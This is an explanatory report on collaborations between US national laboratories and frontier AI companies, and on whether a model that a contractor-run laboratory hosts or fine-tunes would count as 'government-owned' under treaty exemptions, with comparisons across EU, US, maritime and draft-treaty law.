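# US national laboratories and frontier AI companies: which models count as government-developed?

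## National laboratories, frontier AI companies and the exemption question

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, which research nuclear weapons, energy and basic science. Since 2024 several of them have also worked with the companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put its models on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has worked with government nuclear experts on a tool that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme that brings such work together.

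These collaborations raise the legal question of which AI models are the government's own, and in particular whether a company's model becomes one when a national laboratory runs it or trains it further. Nobody has yet had to answer this question, but it would matter a great deal if states ever signed an agreement to limit or inspect AI models, because some governments would probably want to exempt their own.

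### What the laboratories are

The Department of Energy (DOE) dates from 1977, but Power Magazine's *From the Manhattan Project to Fusion* traces its lineage to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. DOE's national laboratories take on research whose scale, equipment or range of disciplines makes it unsuitable for a university or private firm, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. Ten of them belong to DOE's Office of Science. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque. Other DOE offices oversee the remaining four.

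The government owns the laboratories but operates only one of them itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to a 2020 list of operators from the council of the laboratories' directors (NLDC, 2021). Contractors run the others under management and operating contracts. A contractor may be a company, a university or a consortium. For example, Triad National Security, LLC runs Los Alamos, and Princeton University runs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. DOE can replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory. The contractors' fees average less than 3.5% of a laboratory's annual operating costs.

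The Department of Energy says it uses this arrangement partly because contractors attract scientists who "likely would not work for a Government laboratory". That wording distinguishes the department's contractor-run laboratories from government ones. The law does not always make the same distinction, because a contractor's legal standing varies by statute, but the department's wording is a reason not to assume that the government made everything a national laboratory produces.

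### Weights, training, hosting, adaptation and classifiers

An AI model is a set of numbers together with a recipe for combining them with an input. Frontier models have billions of these numbers or more, but a model with two is enough to explain the terms. Suppose a company sells a model that estimates how fast a metal part corrodes, in micrometres a year, from the temperature in degrees Celsius and the humidity in per cent:

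corrosion = 0.2 × temperature + 0.1 × humidity

At 20 degrees and 50% humidity the estimate is 4 + 5 = 9. The numbers 0.2 and 0.1 are the model's *weights*.

The company found them by *training*. It began with arbitrary weights, such as 0.1 and 0.1, which gave an estimate of 7 for a part that had corroded by 9. Because the estimate was too low, the training program raised both weights slightly. It then moved to the next part on record and continued through thousands of measurements until its estimates were close to the measured values. A company trains a language model in much the same way, except that the model predicts the next piece of a text and the records are a large share of everything people have written. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. The result is a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

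*Hosting* means running a finished model on one's own computers without changing its weights. If a laboratory copies the weights 0.2 and 0.1 onto its machine and enters the same temperature and humidity as the company, it also gets 9. NNSA (2025) described hosting when it announced that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3.

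*Adaptation* changes the weights. Fine-tuning is its common, small-scale form. Suppose the laboratory has secret measurements of an alloy that damp air damages unusually badly. It continues training the company's model on those measurements, and the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.16. The estimate for the same conditions is now 4 + 8 = 12. One weight is unchanged, and most of the other's value still comes from the company's data, but the laboratory's model can now give answers that the company's cannot.

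A *classifier* sorts things into categories. The corrosion model becomes one with an added rule that labels a part "inspect" if the estimate is above 10 and "leave" otherwise. The company's weights lead to "leave" and the laboratory's to "inspect". Anthropic compares the classifier it developed with NNSA to an email spam filter that looks for worrying conversations about nuclear technology instead of junk mail. Such a classifier is also an AI model, so an agreement might have to treat it separately from the larger model whose conversations it checks.

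### What each side brings

Classified knowledge is the hardest thing for a company to get elsewhere. A tester checking whether a model would help somebody build a nuclear weapon has to know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic gives this as its reason for going to NNSA. It reports that in April 2024 it became the first frontier company to have NNSA and the laboratories evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment.

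The laboratories also have data and many expert users. Their experimental facilities produce results "unavailable anywhere else in the world", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's (2025) announcement of its partnership with OpenAI. At a one-day event on 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists from nine laboratories tried OpenAI's models on more than 4,000 research questions, according to OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) explains that the scientists' structured feedback was meant to inform future systems, so some of the benefit goes to the commercial product.

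Supercomputers are the most visible part of the laboratories' contribution. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips and ranked 19th in the world in August 2025, and NNSA (2026) has since announced plans for two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. AI companies have very large computers of their own, so OpenAI is probably drawn to Venado less for its computing power than for its place on a classified network, where researchers from the three weapons laboratories can use a model on problems such as the ageing of plutonium.

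In return, the companies supply models that the laboratories have not built themselves, and people who know how to use them. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes an agreement to deploy a reasoning model on Venado and have OpenAI researchers with security clearances advise on safety. Anthropic offered DOE Claude and a team of engineers who could build AI agents (models that take actions) and connect Claude to scientific instruments.

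The Genesis Mission puts the same exchange on a national scale. A presidential adviser quoted in the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes its purpose as connecting scientific data with "the most advanced American AI". The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The first agreements were memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which state an intent to cooperate, usually without binding duties or payment. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the signatories.

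More substantial commitments came later through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Department of Energy launched (University of Washington, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium*, 2026). By July 2026 it included all 17 laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*, 2026). The programme had by then chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

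Either side can also pull out. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. DOE began to review all its Anthropic contracts (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). At the time Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In August a district judge found the government's actions unlawful (Alder 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). In September an appeals court upheld a separate Pentagon measure against the company (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). If the government has to argue with a supplier about who decides what a model may do once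 it is in government hands, it does not obviously own the model the way it owns a building.

### The sample clause

An agreement on AI could exempt governments in two ways. An owner-based exemption depends on who owns or developed a model, while a use-based exemption depends on what the model is used for, such as military work. A government-owned model used for cancer research would qualify for an owner-based exemption but not a military one, and the reverse would be true of a company's model used for weapons research.

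The wording of real exemptions varies, so it helps to have one fixed text to test:

> This agreement does not apply to AI models developed or owned by the government of a Party.

A Party is a state that has joined the agreement. The clause is an illustration, and no AI treaty with such an exemption is known to be in force. The exemption is owner-based, and the word "or" means it applies if a government either developed the model or owns it.

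Suppose a company trains a frontier model with its own money. A national laboratory copies the weights onto a government-owned machine, and the laboratory's scientists, who work for the operating contractor, train the model further on secret weapons data. Similar copying has happened on Venado. The further training is an assumption added to make the case hard. NNSA wrote of running OpenAI's models on Venado but did not mention changing their weights.

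It is unclear whether the resulting model is exempt. The government owns the computer that stores the weights, but that does not settle who owns the weights, and the contract may leave them with the company. It is also unclear whether the government "developed" the model, since the company did nearly all of the training and the laboratory did the part that makes this version different and secret. Even if that part counts as development, the people who did it work for a contractor, and it is not clear that they are "the government".

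The five ordinary tests of whether a model is the government's are who operates it, who funded it, who owns it, who controls it and what purpose it serves. They give different results here. A contractor operates the model. The company funded the original training, and the government funded the rest. Ownership depends on a contract that outsiders may never see. The government controls access to the classified copy, though the company's terms may still restrict its use. Only the purpose is plainly governmental, and the sample clause does not mention it.

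A company that gives a laboratory a copy of its model still has the original weights and can go on selling access to them. If the exemption covers "the model", it might also cover the commercial version, and a company could then escape the agreement by lending a copy to a laboratory. If it covers only the laboratory's copy, two nearly identical files fall under different rules, and foreign inspectors would be allowed to examine only the commercial version, which lacks the secret training.

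### Main collaborations and related events, April 2024 to October 2026

| Date | Parties | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic, NNSA, DOE laboratories | Began evaluating Claude for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment | Anthropic |
| 10 July 2024 | OpenAI, Los Alamos | Agreed to study the safe use of AI in bioscience laboratories | OpenAI |
| 30 January 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Los Alamos | Announced an agreement to put an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado | OpenAI |
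| 28 February 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, nine laboratories | Held the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam" to test frontier models on research problems | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Anthropic, NNSA, DOE laboratories | Announced a jointly developed nuclear classifier | Anthropic, Salem |
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI, Los Alamos, NNSA | Announced that OpenAI's models were running on Venado's classified network | NNSA |
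| November 2025 | White House, DOE | Launched the Genesis Mission | White House |
| 18 December 2025 | DOE and 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI | Announced MOUs on the Genesis Mission | Department of Energy |
| 9 February 2026 | DOE, its laboratories, companies and universities | Launched the Genesis Mission Consortium | University of Washington |
| 27 February 2026 | President Trump, federal agencies | Ordered an end to federal use of Anthropic's technology; DOE began a review | Salem, Axios |
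| 16 July 2026 | NNSA, Los Alamos, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NVIDIA | Unveiled plans for the Mission and Vision supercomputers | NNSA |
| 22 July 2026 | DOE, consortium members | Announced the first Genesis projects and over $800 million in partner commitments | Department of Energy |
| 28 August 2026 | Federal district court | Found the government's actions against Anthropic unlawful | Alder |
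| 25 September 2026 | Federal appeals court | Let the Pentagon's separate "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic stand | Huamani |
| 8 October 2026 | 11 companies, Genesis Mission Consortium | Committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits | Wilkinson |
| 8 October 2026 | DOE | Added 18 awards, for a first-year total of 297 projects | Department of Energy |

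## How laws and treaties exempt governments from AI rules

Few of the exemptions governments have written for themselves resemble the sample clause. Most depend on what a system is for or who runs it. The closest match to an exemption based on ownership is a 1982 rule about ships.

### Two European texts

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI sold or used in the EU, exempts some AI systems based on their use. Under Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the regulation does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as their sale or use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The Act's *Recital 24*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, adds that the entity may be public or private.

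The regulation therefore does not cover a targeting system that a private company builds for an army. But Article 2(3) does not exempt a model that a health ministry builds to plan hospital admissions, even though the ministry paid for it, owns it and runs it.

The word "exclusively" fits general-purpose models badly, because people use them for many different purposes. If a company sells the same system to an army and to schools, then under Recital 24 the company must comply with the regulation because the schools' use is civilian, but the army's own use stays exempt.

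The limits of the exempt purposes are also hard to define. An earlier draft excluded only "military purposes", and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) pointed out that it was unclear whether this included peacekeeping, conflict prevention or help for another country's fight against terrorism. The final text added defence and national security, which probably covers most of those cases. But a contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that national security is itself difficult to separate from public security, both in interpretation and in practice.

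Article 2(3) exempts AI *systems*, meaning finished products, but does not mention the general-purpose *models* inside them, for which the regulation sets separate duties. The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both. A company whose model is used in a military product therefore cannot be sure that it is exempt from the duties of a model developer. The sample clause, by contrast, exempts models but does not specify whether products built on them are also exempt.

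The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that applies mainly to governments. Article 3, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), requires each state to apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private actors, a state only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this treatment of public and private actors to the convention's negotiation within the Council of Europe.

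Two exceptions exclude much of a weapons laboratory's work from the convention. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The convention also does not cover national defence. It would still cover a public laboratory's climate research.

The phrase "acting on their behalf" places a government's contractors under duties in the convention but would exempt them in the sample clause. If a government seeks an exemption under one treaty by claiming that its contractors act on its behalf, it also supports the argument that they are bound under another.

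### American definitions

US federal law has a category of "national security systems", which have their own security standards. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020), these are information systems that an agency or its contractor uses or operates, or that another organisation uses or operates "on behalf of an agency". The system must also either serve a listed function (intelligence, national security cryptology, military command, weapons, or the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions) or be protected at all times by the procedures for classified information.

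This definition differs from the European exemption because it includes a condition about classified information. A classified network such as Venado's would probably meet that condition even when a physicist used the model to study distant stars, because the condition concerns how the agency guards the system. The definition has no condition about who owns the system or who paid for it.

Another part of the code defines the same term more narrowly. The version in Counsel Stack's *40 U.S.C. § 11103* covers only systems "operated by the Federal Government", with almost the same list of functions but no mention of contractors. Read literally, a computer at a contractor-run laboratory could meet the broader definition but not this one. A court might interpret the narrower definition to include contractors, but their mention in the broader one suggests that Congress would have named them here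 if it had meant to include them.

The broader version now appears in AI policy. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a summary of a presidential order of June 2026, cites § 3552 and shortens it to systems operated "by or on behalf of the federal government". The order also creates a category called "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A rule of that kind classifies models only by what they can do, so it avoids the question of whose they are.

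Whether California's law on frontier models applies depends first on who counts as a developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which is one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Developers must publish reports on new models and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

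The act's enacted text does not limit "person" to nongovernmental bodies, which would exempt every model that a government trains. It also does not expressly extend the word to governments. The main chapter defines twelve terms, but "person" is not one of them, so whether the word includes governments depends on general rules for reading statutes. This gap matters for Livermore, which is in California and has a private contractor.

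SB 53 contains narrower exemptions. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", whoever built the model. The act also does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. For example, if a classified contract forbids a company to disclose an incident that the act requires it to report within 15 days, the company does not have to report it, but the rest of the act still applies. The contract is enough to create this exemption, without any transfer of the model.

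### Ships in government service

States have argued about the status of their ships for far longer. Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts warships and certain other state vessels from the convention's rules on protecting the marine environment. The vessel must be both "owned or operated by a State" and used, for the time being, "only on government non-commercial service". The state must still ensure that its exempt ships comply with the convention as far as is reasonable and practicable.

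The U.S. Navy considers nearly the same formula to be customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, and applies it to unmanned vessels and aircraft too. In the Navy's view, foreign authorities may not arrest, search or inspect such craft, which is the protection a government would most want for a model containing weapons secrets.

Under this rule, a state's research ship is exempt while it surveys the seabed but loses the exemption when the state hires it out to carry grain. A private vessel can gain the exemption if the state takes over its operation for government work. Applied to AI, the rule would exempt a copy of a model that only the government uses, but the agreement would still cover the company's commercial service. A government also could not exempt a model merely by buying it.

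A ship that changes service leaves its old one, but a laboratory can copy a model's weights and put the two copies to different uses at the same time. A rule borrowed from Article 236 would therefore have to apply to each copy separately.

### Draft treaties on advanced AI

Most draft treaties to restrain advanced AI are meant to cover state projects. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit "the civilian or military development" of AI systems above a limit of 10^24 operations. It has no exemption for models that a state builds or owns.

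*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a threat to human survival. Each state would promise not to conduct training runs above 10^24 operations and not to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Article IV of a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same two promises. It hardly matters whether a national laboratory is legally part of the government, because one of the two promises covers it either way.

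This draft would cover the laboratories' work. It counts fine-tuning as training and caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. Any run above 10^22 operations requires an advance report that includes the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If Los Alamos wanted to use 5 × 10^22 operations to train a company's model on nuclear weapons data, the run would be under the cap, but staff of an international body would be entitled to supervised access to the data, and a Chinese inspector could refuse permission. A government might ask for an exemption to avoid this.

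Scher and colleagues propose narrower exemptions. Under their draft, a technical body could authorise exceptions based on use, for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology. Sites sensitive for national security could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but they would still have to show that they were not running prohibited training. The draft also lists "every supercomputer" among the chip clusters that states must declare, which would include Venado whatever model it was running.

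Both drafts are proposals by advocates, so they are weak evidence of what governments would sign. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the major powers to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. The texts that governments have adopted all make some exception for defence or national security.

### The five tests

These rules connect a system to a government by who operates, owns or controls it, or by its purpose. None of them relies on funding, but funding belongs on the list because people often assume that a government owns what it has paid for.

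Under the *operator* test, a model is the government's if a government body runs it, which means keeping it working on a computer and handling its inputs and outputs. A model that an army unit runs on its own server with its own staff meets this test. The test gives no clear answer when a company runs a model in its own data centre for the sole use of one agency. The words "operated by the Federal Government" in § 11103 suggest that this is not a government system, while the contractor wording in § 3552 suggests that it is.

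Under the *funding* test, a model is the government's if public money paid for its development. This is easy to apply when an agency pays the whole cost of training a model from scratch. It is harder when a company spends $1 billion on the original training and a laboratory spends $1 million adapting the result, because the public share is about 0.1% and the test sets no minimum. Donations also complicate the test. If a laboratory trains its own model with computing credits that a company donated, the main expense is private.

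*Ownership* means legal rights in the weights, including the right to copy them, pass them on and stop others from doing so. If an agency buys all those rights and the seller deletes its copies, the government owns the model. A permanent licence is harder to classify, because the government may own the disk and be free to use its copy forever while the company keeps the right to sell the same weights to everyone else. It is unclear whether the drafters meant "owned by" to cover owning a copy or only owning the rights.

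*Control* is the final say over who may use a model, for what, and whether anyone may change it or switch it off. A government has control when a copy runs on an isolated government network and the contract does not limit its use. Often the agency decides who can log in but the company's terms rule out certain uses, so neither has full control. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such terms. SB 53 treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other "directly or indirectly", but does not specify how much control is enough.

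The *purpose* test counts a model as the government's if it is used for a function on an agreed list of state functions. A model that helps to command troops meets the test under both the EU and US lists. Suppose a scientist uses the same model to study ageing plutonium and battery materials. If the test applies to each use, only the plutonium work is exempt. If it applies to the model as a whole and the rule contains the word "exclusively", neither use is exempt.

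### How the wording changes the sample clause

The sample clause exempts models "developed or owned by the government of a Party". Four hypothetical cases show how much this wording affects which models are exempt.

- **Hosted:** a company trains a model for general sale and keeps the rights. A contractor-run laboratory runs an unchanged copy for the Department of Energy.
- **Adapted:** the laboratory trains its copy further, and the contract is unclear about who owns the result.
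- **Commissioned:** a company trains a new model to an agency's order, keeps the rights, and runs the model for the agency.
- **Bought:** an agency buys all the rights in a finished commercial model and licenses it to an airline, which runs it for its own business.

| The clause exempts models... | Hosted | Adapted | Commissioned | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "developed by" the government | No | Unclear | No | No |
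| "developed for" the government | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| "owned by" the government | No | Depends on the contract | No | Yes |
| "operated by or on behalf of" the government | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The clause combines "developed by" with "owned by". It exempts the airline's model, which does no government work, but not the model a company built to order for the government. It is unclear whether the clause exempts the adapted model, which is the most likely of the four to contain secrets.

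Whether a model is "developed by" a government depends on who did the work. SB 53 gives one possible definition, in which the developer is whoever trained the model or "initiated" the training. On that reading, an agency that orders a model might count as its developer alongside the company, which would make the "No" for the commissioned model less certain. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model has also initiated some training, but whether a small amount is enough depends on separate thresholds.

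"Developed for" depends on the customer the developer had in mind, and it is the easiest wording to abuse. A company could describe an ordinary product as a government edition, or accept a small government order before training begins, and then sell the model to the public. The model would stay exempt because later sales do not change whom it was developed for. It is unclear whether this wording covers the adapted model, because the company made the original for everyone and only the laboratory's changes were for the government.

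An advantage of the "owned by" test is that a contract can settle in advance whether the government owns a model. But the government and the company can write the contract to suit themselves, and if it is secret, other states have to take their word for it.

How much an "on behalf of" exemption covers depends on the verb before the phrase. "Operated on behalf of" gives the widest exemption for work at the laboratories, because it covers even a hosted copy that nobody at the laboratory has changed. It also largely avoids the question of whether an operating contractor is part of the government, since the contractor only has to be acting for the government. "Developed on behalf of" is much narrower, and is also narrower than "developed for". A company that builds a model at its own risk and hopes to sell it to an army has arguably developed it for the army, but not on the army's behalf, because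 the army never asked it to.

The exemption's scope also depends on its conjunctions, because each "or" adds a way to qualify and each "and" adds a condition. If the clause covered only models that a government owns *and* uses solely in non-commercial service, as Article 236 might suggest, the airline's model would lose its exemption. So would a model that a government owned outright and used for weapons research, if the same copy also served paying customers.

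## Whether a contractor-run laboratory is part of the government

At 16 of the 17 national laboratories, the people running a model would work for a contractor, so the operator test depends on whether the contractor counts as a government body. The answer varies by purpose under American law. For example, a state may tax the contractor as a private company, but may not treat it worse than other companies because it works for the government.

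### How an operating contract works

Triad National Security, LLC runs Los Alamos under a management and operating contract with NNSA (*Solicitation, Offer and Award*, 2017). Triad's members are the Battelle Memorial Institute (a nonprofit research organisation), the University of California and the Texas A&M University System.

Suppose Triad's scientists want a new cluster of chips to train a model. The government owns the site, and Triad may not buy or lease more land without written authorisation from an NNSA contracting officer. Triad orders the chips, but ownership normally passes directly from the seller to the government. This was already typical when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), a case about contractors' taxes. The government also owns most of the scientists' records, while rights in inventions and software depend on separate intellectual property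 terms.

The scientists work for Triad, which hires and trains them. Under the contract they "shall not be deemed employees of the NNSA or the Government". NNSA has more influence over the senior managers. If Triad replaces one of them within three years without approval, it forfeits three years of reimbursement for that person's salary.

NNSA and Triad both direct the laboratory's work. NNSA issues guidance for the laboratory's yearly strategic plan, decides how closely to oversee it, and has access to all its facilities, information and staff. NNSA can halt any of the work, or give it to another contractor or to its own employees. Triad sets the laboratory's internal policies and is responsible for the quality of the results whether or not NNSA has checked them. So NNSA might decide that Los Alamos needs a model for plutonium research, but Triad's scientists would probably choose the training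 data and judge when the model was good enough.

The government pays nearly all the cost, reimbursing Triad's allowable expenses and adding a fee. For the sixth full year of the contract, NNSA estimated the cost of NNSA and DOE work at $2.18 billion and set a maximum fee of $49.7 million, more than half of which depended on its evaluation of Triad's performance. Triad earned $47.2 million, or about 2.2% of the estimated cost. If a training run failed, the government would normally pay for the wasted electricity, and Triad would risk only part of its fee.

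Contractors also run the other two weapons laboratories. Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC (LLNS) runs Livermore, and NNSA plans to extend its contract to September 2031 without competition, according to *Justification for Other Than Full and Open Competition* (2024), the procurement website HigherGov's summary of an official notice. National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), a Honeywell subsidiary, runs Sandia under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* (2021).

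All 16 contractor-run laboratories are *federally funded research and development centres*, or FFRDCs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, has this status under its contract with the Department of Energy. Federal purchasing rules reserve the status for long-term research needs that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. An FFRDC has unusual access to government data and to other companies' confidential information. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms. Triad's contract also requires that running Los Alamos be the company's sole purpose. FFRDC status therefore ties a laboratory more closely to the government than an ordinary supplier, but the operator is still not an agency and its staff are not civil servants.

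A model would clearly pass the operator test if federal staff at the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) trained and ran it. But NETL also uses support contractors, so who did the work could matter even there.

### New Mexico's taxes on laboratory contractors

In the 1970s New Mexico taxed businesses' gross receipts at 4%, and charged a matching tax on the use of property bought in other states. The US government sued in 1975 to protect three contractors from most of these taxes. Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary of Western Electric, managed the Sandia laboratories. The Zia Company did maintenance and related work at Los Alamos, and its subsidiary Los Alamos Constructors did construction there. The case applies directly to Sandia's operator but only by analogy to Triad, which operates Los Alamos, because none of the three contractors ran the research there.

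Several facts supported the government's case. It owned everything the contractors bought for the laboratories, and the contractors paid their suppliers and staff from a bank account that held only federal money. Sandia Corporation took no fee and did only federally sponsored research. In 1977, two years into the lawsuit, the government amended the contracts to call each contractor its agent "for certain purposes".

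The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for New Mexico. The Constitution protects the federal government from state taxes, but the court held that a contractor shares this immunity only if it and the government "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities". Government officials did not run these contractors' daily operations, and the contractors were private companies with interests of their own. Even Sandia Corporation benefited from its unpaid work, because it gained expertise and free licences to some of its employees' inventions.

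The court gave no weight to the 1977 amendments because it did not want a constitutional immunity to depend on somebody "changing a few words in a contract". It also pointed out that the government had chosen contractors over its own employees to get industry's expertise without the burden of federal purchasing rules. Other countries could make the same complaint if the United States called a laboratory part of its government only when an AI agreement made that convenient.

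A contractor can still be close enough to the government to share its immunity. In a 1954 case that the court distinguished, a contractor bought equipment openly as the government's purchasing agent, needed approval for each purchase and was not itself liable for the price. The court treated those sales as sales to the United States. In 1960, it upheld immunity for a contractor that received only a one-dollar fee for its work. By analogy, a laboratory that trained a model to NNSA's detailed instructions, with approval at every stage, would have a better claim to be acting as the government than one whose scientists designed the project themselves.

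The Supreme Court applied the New Mexico test again in 1999, when it let Arizona tax Blaze Construction, another federal contractor. When NNSA chose Triad to run Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2018, Los Alamos County did not know whether it would keep receiving gross receipts tax from the laboratory's operator, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update*.

### Washington's law on Hanford workers

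Private contractors now employ most of the people cleaning up Hanford, a site in Washington State where the US government once produced nuclear weapons material. In 2018 the state made it easier for these workers to claim compensation for illness by presuming that Hanford had caused certain diseases unless there was clear and convincing evidence that it had not. The law covered people who worked "directly or indirectly" for the United States, but another provision excluded federal employees, so it applied only to the contractors' staff. The federal government, which pays those contractors' compensation claims, would have borne the cost.

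The Supreme Court unanimously held Washington's law unconstitutional in *United States v. Washington* (2022). A state may not regulate the federal government directly, and it may not discriminate against the government or "those with whom it deals", which includes contractors. A neutral law can stand even if it raises the government's costs, but Washington's law imposed costs on the federal government that state and private employers did not bear.

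Congress can consent to this kind of discrimination, but only in clear terms. Washington State relied on a federal statute that lets states apply their compensation laws to federal property. The Supreme Court said the statute might cover only a state's general laws, so it rejected the state's argument. Washington had by then replaced its own law with one covering workers at any radiological hazardous waste facility, and the Court did not rule on the new law.

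This decision is consistent with the one on New Mexico's taxes. The Hanford contractors were separate from the government, but a state that could single them out could easily make the government pay. The same reasoning would protect a firm that ran the site's canteen, so protection from discrimination is weak evidence that a contractor is part of the government.

### Injuries, copyright and records

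The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States when its employees negligently injure them. The Act covers employees of any "federal agency", a term that can include a corporation acting mainly as an instrument of the government but "does not include any contractor with the United States" (28 U.S.C. § 2671). A visitor injured by a Triad technician at Los Alamos would therefore normally have to sue Triad. This definition applies only to claims under the Act.

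Under 17 U.S.C. 105, works of the US government have no copyright in the United States. The statute defines these as works that federal officers or employees prepare as part of their official duties. If NETL's federal staff wrote a program for training models, it would have no copyright. If Triad's staff wrote the same program, it could have copyright, even if they wrote it on a government computer and at the government's expense. Of these rules, this one is closest to the phrase "developed by the government", and it does not treat the work of a contractor's scientists as the government's.

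The rules on records support the opposite conclusion. DOE's standard contract clause, *Access to and ownership of records* (2014), makes the government the owner of all records that a contractor acquires or generates in doing its work, with listed exceptions. The exceptions, which the contractor may keep, include personnel files, legal advice and protected information from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract between a laboratory and an outside partner.

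Under a Department of Energy regulation (2022), 10 CFR 1004.3, the department makes records it owns under a contract available to the public even if only the contractor holds them, unless a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. A Los Alamos report on a model's mistakes about alloys could therefore be available to the public while it was still on Triad's computers. But if the contractor certifies that disclosing technical data with commercial value would cause competitive harm, the department releases the data only when it possesses them.

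It is unclear whether a model's weights are "records" in this sense. The clause covers everything a contractor generates in its work, which could include a file of weights, but its provisions on archives and retention schedules suggest that the drafters had documents in mind. If weights count, the government could own the file for a model that its employees did not develop, unless an exception applied. Because the sample clause uses "or", government ownership would then be enough to exempt the model, and no one would have to decide whether Triad is part of the government.

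### The argument that a laboratory's work is the government's work

Suppose the contract left ownership of the weights unclear. To exempt a model trained at Los Alamos, the United States would have to show that the government had developed it. It could argue as follows:

1. The government owns the laboratory's site and equipment and pays its costs.
2. The government decides what the laboratory is for, and can inspect, redirect or stop its work.
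3. The contractor does nothing except run the laboratory.
4. When an organisation does only the work that a government has engaged it to do, using the government's property and money, its work is the government's work.
5. A model that the laboratory trains is therefore one that the government has developed.

The claim about property and money is largely true, but DOE does not pay for everything. In the same sixth year, NNSA estimated the cost of "strategic partnership projects", which laboratories carry out for other sponsors, at $324 million, about 13% of the combined total. Many of these sponsors are federal agencies, but some are private, and a model trained at a private sponsor's expense would not fit the argument. The New Mexico decision also poses a difficulty for the argument, because the government owned the property and paid the costs in that case too.

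NNSA can direct the contractor, but mostly by setting goals and checking results. Developing a model consists largely of smaller decisions about data, methods and testing, and the contractor's scientists make most of those. The government could reply that senior officials at an agency rarely choose training data either, but an agency's scientists are officials themselves. Triad's contract also forbids it to perform any "inherently governmental function", such as awarding a government contract. Scientific research is evidently not such a function, since Triad is allowed to do it, but research can still be done for the government even if people other than officials may do it.

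That the contractor exists solely to run the laboratory is the easiest premise to prove for Triad, because its contract requires this. But Triad's members have other business. They also share in the fee, and their reputations probably benefit from running a famous laboratory. In 1982 the Supreme Court found that Sandia Corporation received private benefits of this kind even though it worked unpaid.

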